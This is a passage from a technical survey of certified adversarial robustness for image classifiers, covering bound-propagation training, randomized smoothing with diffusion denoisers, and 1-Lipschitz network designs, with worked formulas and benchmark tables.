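| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

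At the small radius, the mixture adds 12 points of clean accuracy and 7 of certified accuracy to interval training. At 8/255, it adds about 4 points of clean accuracy but only half a point of certified accuracy, and SortNet is better on both measures. The figures for MTL-IBP may be slightly too high because De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings on the test images, which they call seemingly standard practice in the area.

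Certified accuracy is still very low on larger datasets. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the best network in the same study reaches 13.30% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. De Palma and colleagues contrast earlier certified results on these reduced images with an empirical robust accuracy of 57.70% on ordinary ImageNet at 4/255, four times that radius.

More recent work has kept the mixture and changed its ingredients. Melis and colleagues replace L_adv with distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another one, the teacher. Their teacher has the same design and has already gone through adversarial training. The new network sees an attacked image and has to reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean version. The loss is

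L = (1 − α) KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α L_ver,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Compared with MTL-IBP, this replaces the single correct label in the adversarial term with the teacher's graded opinion, which might show that a picture of a cat also looks somewhat like a dog. Apart from the cost of training the teacher, it adds one evaluation of the teacher per step to the usual attack and interval computation.

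Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on several benchmarks, but this claim doesn't cover other designs such as SortNet. In a like-for-like comparison, imitating the teacher's class scores gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than imitating its internal features. Certification after training still relies on branch and bound, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

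### The trial with generated images

None of these gains came from extra training images. Altstidl and colleagues, who mainly studied networks with limited sensitivity, tested extra images in a side experiment with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They added between 50,000 and 10 million images generated by the diffusion model EDM and trained for either 260 epochs, as De Palma and colleagues had, or 520. They set α to 0.5 in most runs and to 0.05 in others.

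The caption of their results table labels the upper block as clean accuracy and the lower block as certified accuracy. These labels must have been swapped, because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy and every nonzero figure in the upper block is well below its counterpart in the lower block. With the labels corrected, the results for α = 0.5 are as follows.

| Generated images | Clean, 260 epochs | Certified, 260 epochs | Clean, 520 epochs | Certified, 520 epochs |
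|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.69% | 35.08% | 54.68% | 35.95% |
| 50,000 | 55.46% | 34.14% | 55.64% | 34.74% |
| 100,000 | 57.70% | 32.04% | 55.88% | 34.57% |
| 200,000 | 66.04%* | 21.07%* | 57.34% | 33.05% |
| 500,000 | 79.31%* | 0.34%* | 68.63%* | 17.57%* |
| 1 million | error | error | 79.10%* | 0.54%* |
| 5 million | 94.60% | 0.00% | 94.60%* | 0.00%* |
| 10 million | 94.82% | 0.00% | 95.09% | 0.00% |

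An asterisk marks a run whose verification was unfinished after 24 hours. Altstidl and colleagues stopped these runs to have results in time for the paper's discussion period, so the percentages cover only the images checked by then. They projected that some configurations would have needed up to about two weeks. These figures are therefore rough, but the collapse is far too large for the time limit to explain.

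Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data. Their run without generated images comes within half a point of De Palma and colleagues' published figures on both measures, so the basic training set-up worked. Something went wrong as the dataset grew, but judging by the results, the generated images were probably not the cause.

### A likely cause of the collapse

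A clean accuracy of about 95% matches that of a network not trained for robustness. The certified accuracy of 0% is due to the networks' actual fragility, not to loose bounds. Altstidl and colleagues remark that runs with this result often finished quickly because a PGD attack had already found adversarial examples.

Half the weight in their loss was supposed to go to an adversarial term at 8/255. Wang and colleagues got strong empirical robustness from adversarial training with generated images, so a network trained on such a loss for many epochs should have at least some robustness. It seems more likely that the runs with millions of images trained almost entirely on the ordinary loss, or at radii close to zero.

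The ramp-up schedule could explain this. In the main experiments of Altstidl and colleagues, an epoch always means 50,000 images, however many generated images are available. Suppose the MTL-IBP program did the same, but scaled the warm-up and ramp-up with the size of the whole dataset. Adding 200,000 generated images would make the dataset five times as large, so the ramp-up would take 400 epochs instead of 80. Training for 260 epochs would then stop before the radius reached its target.

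We can check this against the table. If the dataset is k times its original size, warm-up takes k epochs and ramp-up takes 80k epochs, so after T epochs a fraction (T − k)/(80k) of the ramp is complete. At α = 0.5, the ramp would have finished in seven runs: those with up to 100,000 generated images at 260 epochs, and those with up to 200,000 at 520 epochs. These are exactly the runs at that α that kept certified accuracy above 32%.

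In the unfinished runs, too, certified accuracy is lower where less of the ramp was completed, as expected. By the formula, the run with 200,000 images and 260 epochs completed 64% of the ramp and reached 21.07% certified accuracy, and the run with 500,000 images and 520 epochs completed 58% and reached 17.57%. The formula gives 30% for one million images at 520 epochs and 28% for 500,000 at 260 epochs. These two runs differ by a factor of two in both data and training time, but their certified accuracies (0.54% and 0.34%) and clean accuracies (79.10% and 79.31%) are almost the same. With five or ten million images, no run would have completed more than about 5% of the ramp.

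The runs at α = 0.05 follow the same pattern. At 260 epochs, certified accuracy was 28.71% without generated images and 8.12% with 200,000. At 520 epochs, which would have given the ramp time to finish, the corresponding figures were 27.76% and 26.72%.

This explanation is an inference from the published figures and schedules, and the training code could confirm or refute it. It fits enough of the numbers to be taken seriously. If it is right, the collapse is not evidence either way on whether generated images help MTL-IBP.

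Even the seven runs that finished the ramp give little evidence that generated images help. At 520 epochs, certified accuracy falls from 35.95% to 33.05% as the number of generated images rises to 200,000. A longer ramp leaves fewer epochs at the full radius, so the schedule could account for some of this decline too. The schedule less easily explains the result with 50,000 generated images. By the same calculation, that run had 358 epochs at the full radius, twice as many as the 260-epoch run without generated images, but its certified accuracy was slightly lower, at 34.74% against 35.08%. However, Altstidl and colleagues say that changing the random seed can shift certified accuracy by half a point or more. Also, 50,000 images is a small addition compared with the several hundred thousand from which adversarial training gained most.

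A fair repeat would use the same number of ramp-up steps in every run, regardless of dataset size, and compare training with and without one million generated images. The compute needed for verification should be manageable at α = 0.5, because De Palma and colleagues certified 34.61% of the test images at this setting with interval arithmetic alone, and branch and bound raised the figure only to 35.44%.

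## Randomized smoothing and generative models used as denoisers

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and predicts the most common class. It derives a certificate from the size of the majority. Unlike bound propagation, it does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for a classifier of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence could handle at the time.

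### From a majority to a radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g assigns to an image x the class that f is most likely to return for x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose that f returns class A for these noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A everywhere within Euclidean distance

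R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the two probabilities. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. A classifier loses the most votes for A if it answers something else exactly where the moved cloud is densest compared with the original one. The ratio of the two densities rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant in every perpendicular direction. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side. To give A a probability of p_A at x, this boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the image towards it lowers A's probability to

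Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the same argument, a rival class's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A remains the majority class as long as its lower bound exceeds this upper bound, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R. Cohen and colleagues also showed that R is the largest radius that can be certified without knowing more about f, because for every longer δ, some classifier fits the same probabilities but has a different majority class once the input is shifted by δ.

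For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at this level has a Euclidean length of about 28, so the certificate covers changes up to roughly 1/24 of that length.

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f can classify very noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy copies of the images. A larger σ increases the radius but also obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, their classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

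### The protocol and its ceiling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The usual α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound for p_A and setting p_B to 1 − p_A. Otherwise abstain.

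The second batch must be fresh because the class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck, so reusing those votes would inflate the estimate.

The number of samples limits the certified radius even if the vote is unanimous. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so after a unanimous vote the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of 1.91 at σ = 0.5, however large the true radius is. The maximum is 1.60 with 10,000 votes and only 2.17 with a million.

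The failure probability α is much easier to improve. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius from 1.91 to about 1.82. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy barely depends on α. A user who can draw enough samples can therefore make a false certificate very unlikely.

### What the samples cost

On one graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. For a certified accuracy near 50%, a sample of 500 gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so accuracy differences of two or three points between smoothing papers may be due to the choice of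 images.

A user who wants only a prediction needs fewer samples. With 100 samples, the ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the program abstain often by changing images so that the vote is nearly tied, even when the changes are too small to alter g's prediction.

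*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls smoothing the strongest certification method of its time and names speed as its main weakness. Much of the recent work tries to avoid wasting samples on easy images. Of 100,000 samples, about 40 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, and the rest are useful only for a larger radius or a closer vote. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses the number of samples separately for each image and certifies more than three times faster, but reduces the certified radius by 0.05. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* fixes the radius in advance and adds samples in stages, which cuts the average certification time by a factor of up to 55.

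An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the number of samples was fixed beforehand. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) instead use a sequential test, which keeps a running measure of the evidence and can stop at any moment without raising the failure probability. A small auxiliary model first predicts from the image how the vote will go, so that the test can gather evidence faster. They report similar certification performance with one twentieth of the samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also aims to reduce the sampling required, using a technique called the Laplace Bridge. One can't multiply the reported reductions together, since several of the methods eliminate the same unnecessary samples.

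Another way to save samples is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that uses a single noisy copy of the input. They calibrate it on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their prediction. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, their procedure needs 51 forward passes per image, including 50 for the prediction, compared with 2,000 for their ordinary smoothing run. It approves 56% of images, while smoothing certifies 70%. Because the 5% is an average over inputs, it gives no assurance about any particular image or class, whereas an ordinary smoothing certificate bounds the chance of error for each image.

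### Diffusion models as denoisers

Anyone who already has a good classifier can avoid training it on noise by adding a denoiser, a network that removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. Diffusion models are trained to remove noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined public diffusion models with public classifiers without retraining either.

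Their method needs one conversion. At step t, a diffusion model expects an image that someone has scaled by √α_t and then mixed with noise of variance 1 − α_t. (This α_t is part of the diffusion model's schedule and has nothing to do with the failure probability.) Smoothing adds noise of variance σ² without scaling. The two match if

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

so the program finds the step t that satisfies this equation, multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, and gives it to the diffusion model. The classifier then votes on the result. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier f, and the theorem assumes nothing about f. A diffusion model that invents false details can therefore lower the certified radius but can't invalidate the certificate.

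Carlini and colleagues found that the usual many-step procedure, which adds a little fresh noise after each step, produces sharp pictures whose details often don't belong to the original, and that classifiers do better on the blurry estimate from a single step. A single step also takes far less computation, which matters when each certificate needs thousands of denoised copies. A newer many-step procedure that adds no fresh noise was more accurate than the single step, but it took 35 evaluations of the diffusion model per copy.

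On ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, from a previous best of 57.0%. Much of this gain may be due to the classifier, BEiT, which has 305 million weights and was trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection of photographs, as well as on ImageNet. The diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, later fine-tuned BEiT on noisy images and certified it without a denoiser. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 70.2%. With ResNet-50, a smaller classifier trained only on ImageNet, they found 49.0% with the denoiser and 48.6% with training on noisy images. The diffusion model therefore removes the need to retrain the classifier, but it adds little certified accuracy at this radius.

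The CIFAR-10 experiments separate the effects more clearly. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 and tested it with two classifiers. One was a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a far larger dataset, and the other was a wide residual network trained only on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned both classifiers on training images that they had noised and then denoised. The table shows the results on the full test set.

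| Classifier | External data | Clean | Certified, 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | No | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| ViT | Yes | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Wide residual network, fine-tuned | No | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

(The clean figures belong to the classifiers with σ = 0.25. The last column uses σ = 0.5.)

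Without fine-tuning, external data adds 6 to 7 points. Fine-tuning the residual network adds at least as much, and at radius 1.0 this network does slightly better than the fine-tuned ViT. Denoised images differ slightly from ordinary photographs, and much of the ViT's original advantage seems to have come from handling this difference better. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) goes further by training the classifier on the denoising errors that are hardest for it, and reports the best results so far for this type of smoothing.

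### DiffSmooth and its 53%

DiffSmooth adds a second, smaller round of noise. After denoising each noisy copy of the input, it makes up to 21 versions of the result with fresh noise, averages the classifier's scores for each class, and counts the top class as that copy's single vote. The classifier must be trained on noisy images. Averaging makes the votes more consistent, which raises p_A and therefore the certified radius.

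According to its abstract, DiffSmooth raises the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. The paper's results table includes baselines above 36.0% at that radius, shown here with the other radii.

| Method | Classifier | Clean | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | ResNet-50 | 66.4% | 48.6% | 25.4% | 10.4% |
| Boosting | ResNet-50 ensemble | 68.0% | 57.0% | 38.4% | 21.2% |
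| DiffSmooth | ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 59.2% | 39.6% | 22.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser | BEiT | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| Noise training | BEiT | 82.0% | 70.2% | 38.4% | 17.0% |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT | 83.8% | 77.2% | 53.0% | 24.8% |

The best baseline at radius 1.5 is 38.4%, so the gain is 14.6 points rather than 17. This gain also depends on BEiT and therefore on ImageNet-22K. With ResNet-50 and no external data, DiffSmooth beats the best earlier method by only 1.2 points, which is well within the sampling error for 500 test images. The comparison with noise training on the same network is more convincing, since DiffSmooth adds 14.6 points to BEiT and 11.4 points to a noise-trained ResNet-50 without changing its weights.

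DiffSmooth also makes more predictions. In a second comparison by Zhang and colleagues, every method made 10,000 predictions per image, and DiffSmooth with BEiT reached only about 40% at radius 1.5. Most of this drop occurs because the number of votes limits the radius that can be certified. With five predictions per denoised copy, only 2,000 votes remain, and at σ = 0.5 even a unanimous vote gives a radius of just 1.35. The program therefore has to use σ = 1, where DiffSmooth reaches at most 43.0% with all its predictions.

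However, matching the number of predictions disadvantages DiffSmooth more than matching running time would, because denoising takes nearly all the time. With ResNet-50, certifying one ImageNet image took 564 seconds with one prediction per denoised copy and 608 seconds with five. Denoising alone took 553 seconds. At equal running time, DiffSmooth would keep most of its advantage with ResNet-50.

### Extra images for training

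In all these experiments, the diffusion model denoises inputs at test time and doesn't generate training images, so the 53.0% figure isn't evidence that generated training data helps certification. To test that, experiments would need to add generated images to the training set and leave the rest of the smoothing procedure unchanged.

The clearest numbers come from SmoothAdv, which trains a smoothed classifier on noisy images that an attack has modified to fool the vote. Its inventors also trained a version with 500,000 extra photographs resembling CIFAR-10, which Yair Carmon and colleagues had taken from the since-withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images in 2019 and labelled with a classifier. In the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, these photographs raised SmoothAdv's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.8% to 71.4% at radius 0.25 and from 57.2% to 63.2% at radius 0.5. At radius 1.0 the gain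 was only 1.8 points, and at radius 1.5 certified accuracy fell from 28.8% to 26.2%. The evaluation used 500 test images, so the last two differences could be due to chance.

The extra photographs also helped DiffSmooth. When it used SmoothAdv as its classifier, they raised its certified accuracy from 62.8% to 65.6% at radius 0.5 and from 51.2% to 57.0% at radius 0.75. More training data therefore still helps with a better denoising procedure, at least at moderate radii.

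In 2021, Vikash Sehwag and colleagues replaced the collected photographs with generated ones. They treated the generative model as a proxy for the true distribution of images and studied how well robustness carries over from one to the other. They measured robustness as the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, and proved that this average differs between the proxy and the real images by at most the distance between the two distributions, computed class by class. A closer proxy therefore gives a tighter guarantee, although the theorem doesn't establish how many generated images a network needs. In their experiments, images from diffusion models were more useful than images from the older generative adversarial networks, and generated data raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.6 points. SmoothAdv's largest gains with real photographs were about the same size,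 though the two experiments are not directly comparable.

Randomized smoothing was a natural candidate to benefit from extra data because its base classifier is an ordinary network that has to recognise noisy images, and it can use additional examples as any other network does. Networks that must satisfy a mathematical constraint in every layer may not be able to use them in the same way.

### Smoothing against deterministic methods

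Smoothing still gives higher certified accuracy than the deterministic networks described so far at the same ℓ2 radius. The fine-tuned residual network of Carlini and colleagues has 76.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, and its certificates also hold at the smaller radius of 36/255. The large LOT network reached 64.39% at 36/255, so smoothing leads by at least 12 points there, with both methods trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. But LOT needs one pass through the network for each certificate, while the smoothed classifier needs 100,000 passes through a denoiser and a classifier. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics processor with their ViT. At that rate, one certificate takes about two minutes, and the CIFAR-10 test set takes about two weeks for each value of σ.

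Zargarbashi and colleagues give a similar comparison for ImageNet at radius 0.14. Smoothing with 2,000 passes reached 56.08% certified accuracy, while a deterministic network from 2023 reached 35.0% with one pass. The classifiers have different designs, and the comparison leaves out newer deterministic networks such as LipNeXt.

Smoothing can't certify an image in a single pass. With α = 0.001, the program needs ten unanimous votes to push the lower bound on p_A above one half, and about fifteen to certify a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5. Brau and colleagues therefore present single-pass certification as the main practical advantage of deterministic networks with limited sensitivity. Methods that need fewer samples have cut the number of passes from tens of thousands to hundreds or thousands in many cases, but a system that must certify each image in milliseconds still can't use smoothing with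 a large denoiser.

In 2026, researchers are still improving smoothing at larger radii, where it has its strongest results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) chooses the noise level separately for each input and reports relative gains on ImageNet of 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5.

For ℓ∞, the comparison depends on the radius. Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball of radius R, so without more information about f it guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues call the general difficulty a curse of dimensionality and try to tighten the certificate by also using votes under a second noise distribution.

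On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. The fine-tuned residual network certifies 63.8% of test images at 0.5, slightly more than the 63.24% that MTL-IBP reached at 2/255. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. The best smoothed classifier in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues certifies 27.0% at 1.75, far below SortNet's 40.39%. On full-size ImageNet, an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table above.

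## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

A network can give a certificate after a single pass if its design limits how strongly its scores respond to the input. The Lipschitz constant L of a score function F is the largest factor by which F can magnify a change to its input. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖.

In a 1-Lipschitz network L is at most 1, so the class scores, treated as one vector, never move further than the image does.

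### From a margin to a radius

The certificate depends on L and on the margin M, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. For the ℓ2 norm, the prediction stays the same under every change shorter than

R = M / (√2 L).

*Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L and scores its predicted class y at least M above every rival j. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the score vector changes by some u with ‖u‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of y over j shrinks by at most |u_y| + |u_j|. For any two numbers, |a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²), so this reduction is at most √2‖u‖, and therefore at most √2 L‖δ‖. The lead started at M or more, so it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below M/(√2 L).

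Suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.10 and 2.80. The margin is 0.30 and the radius is 0.30/1.414, or 0.212. The image therefore has a certificate at 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282). A change of length 0.212 could at worst lower the first score by 0.15 and raise the second by 0.15, tying them at 2.95.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is 2L instead of √2 L because each score can change by up to L times the largest pixel change, and the top score can fall by that amount while another score rises by the same amount.

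A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases both the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L tenfold, so the certified radius R stays the same. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

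The same argument gives the radius for randomized smoothing. As Brau and colleagues explain, applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed class probability gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. The gap between two such functions changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so dividing the gap at the input, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), by 2/σ gives the radius from the previous section.

### Why multiplying layer constants fails for ordinary networks

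Computing the Lipschitz constant L of a whole network exactly is impractical, so researchers compute an upper bound. If each layer magnifies changes by at most some factor, the network magnifies them by at most the product of those factors. The factor is 1 for ReLU and the spectral norm of W for a linear layer with weight matrix W. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector.

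In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers has a constant of 2, the product is 2²⁰, or about a million. A margin of 10.2 would then give a certified radius of about 0.000007, less than 1/500 of a grey level.

The true constant can be much smaller than the product of the layers' constants, because the layers may not all stretch the same change as much as they can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

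Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, but doesn't remove the slack in the bound. In the same example, the two rescaled layers together shrink every vector to a quarter of its length. The bound is 1 but the true constant is 0.25, so the certified radius is four times smaller than it could be. This slack can multiply as layers are added.

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact for a stack of such layers. Preserving length also helps training, because the error signal doesn't shrink or grow as it passes back through the layers.

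Ordinary training doesn't keep weights orthogonal. The usual solution is to train an unconstrained matrix V and convert it to an orthogonal one with a fixed formula each time the network runs.

### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use a nineteenth-century formula. Take any square matrix V and form A = V − Vᵀ. This A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then

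Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is orthogonal. To check this, transpose Q and multiply:

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

since I + A and I − A can swap places. The inverse always exists because vᵀAv = 0 for every real vector v. That makes vᵀ(I + A)v equal to ‖v‖², so I + A can't send a nonzero vector to zero.

In two dimensions, A has a single free number a, and Q is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). Setting a = 1 gives a quarter turn, but no finite a gives a half turn. More generally, the method can't produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses any nonzero vector.

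Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which are linear layers that apply one small block of weights (the kernel) at every position. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. On a 32 by 32 grid with 64 values per position, the matrix for the whole convolution has 65,536 rows and columns, which makes it far too large to invert at every training step.

Trockman and Kolter get around this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves and preserves length. After the transform, a convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying 64 values by a 64 by 64 matrix. If all 1,024 of these small matrices preserve length, so does the whole convolution. The layer works as follows:

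1. Transform the kernel and the input.
2. At each frequency, subtract from the kernel's matrix its conjugate transpose, the counterpart of Vᵀ for complex numbers, to get A.
3. Compute y = (I + A)⁻¹x and then y − Ay, where x is the input at that frequency.
4. Transform the result back.

For an n by n grid with c channels (values per position), the inversions take on the order of n²c³ operations, so doubling the channels multiplies the operations by about eight. The Fourier transform also treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined. To shrink the grid, Trockman and Kolter rearrange each 2 by 2 block of positions into one position with four times as many channels, because the layer can't skip positions without losing information.

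### LOT's inverse square root

Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, also work frequency by frequency, but convert V with

W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V.

Multiplying W by Wᵀ gives (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)(VVᵀ)(VVᵀ)^(−1/2) = I, so W is orthogonal. The formula keeps the directions in which V acts and sets every stretch factor to 1. If V triples one coordinate and halves another, W leaves both unchanged.

To compute the inverse square root of B = VVᵀ, LOT uses Newton's iteration. It starts with Y₀ = B and Z₀ = I and repeats

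Y_{k+1} = ½ Y_k(3I − Z_kY_k), Z_{k+1} = ½ (3I − Z_kY_k)Z_k.

If B is close enough to I, Z_k converges to B^(−1/2). The program can first rescale V to ensure this, since rescaling doesn't affect W. For example, when B is the single number 0.25, B^(−1/2) is 2, and Z_k takes the values 1, 1.375, 1.738, 1.951 and 1.998.

The iteration converges more slowly if V nearly flattens some direction. If V shrinks a direction to 0.01 of its length, ten iterations restore it to only about 0.53, even with exact arithmetic. Rounding adds further error, so Xu and colleagues compute the final weights at double the usual precision.

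LOT can represent every orthogonal convolution, because its formula returns W unchanged when W is already orthogonal. Xu and colleagues used 40-layer networks on CIFAR-10 to raise the best certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 59.04% to 63.50%.

### Other designs

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) and the tutorial by Brau and colleagues describe several other designs. In the table, σ is an activation function.

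| Design | How it keeps the layer's constant at 1 or below |
|---|---|
| BCOP | Builds a k by k kernel from 2k − 1 orthogonal matrices |
| SOC | Uses the exponential I + A + A²/2! + … of a skew-symmetric A, cut off after a few terms |
| AOL | Rescales the columns of a weight matrix |
| CPL | Computes x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b) |
| SLL | Combines the form of CPL with the rescaling of AOL |
| Cholesky | Orthogonalizes the rows of a matrix one after another |
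| BRO | Uses I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses some directions and keeps the rest |

AOL gives up exact orthogonality to save computation. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiply column i of a matrix P by

(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2),

and prove that the result has a spectral norm of at most 1. If P has orthogonal columns, the bound is exact. Training tends to bring the matrices close to this case.

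*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents BRO's lack of iteration as an advantage over SOC and LOT, whose approximations can leave a layer slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt instead trains directly on orthogonal matrices, so it has no unconstrained matrix to convert.

### Activations that sort

ReLU never magnifies the difference between two inputs, but it can erase it by mapping both to the same value, as it does when it maps −1 and −2 to 0. Lipschitz networks therefore mostly use MinMax (also called MaxMin), which groups a layer's outputs into pairs and sorts each pair in descending order, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 3) and (−1, −2) stays as it is. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length.

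MinMax is still nonlinear, so the network can compute more than linear functions. For example, it can compute |x| exactly by mapping x to (x, −x)/√2, which preserves length, then applying MinMax to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and adding these two values with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. Brau and colleagues recount that a stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can't compute |x| without shortening the gradient. But Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

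### Neurons that measure ℓ∞ distance

Orthogonal layers suit the ℓ2 norm. For ℓ∞, Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed a different kind of neuron in 2021. It computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any coordinate of the input x and the matching coordinate of a trained vector w, plus a trained number b. If no coordinate of x changes by more than ε, the triangle inequality guarantees that the output changes by at most ε. This holds for every neuron in a layer, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and so is any stack of such layers. The resulting ℓ∞-dist Net needs no orthogonalization and no separate activation function.

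For example, if w = (0, 0.5), b = 0 and x = (0.2, 0.9), the differences are 0.2 and 0.4 and the output is 0.4. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.03 keeps the output between 0.37 and 0.43. To certify an image at 8/255, the network's margin must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063.

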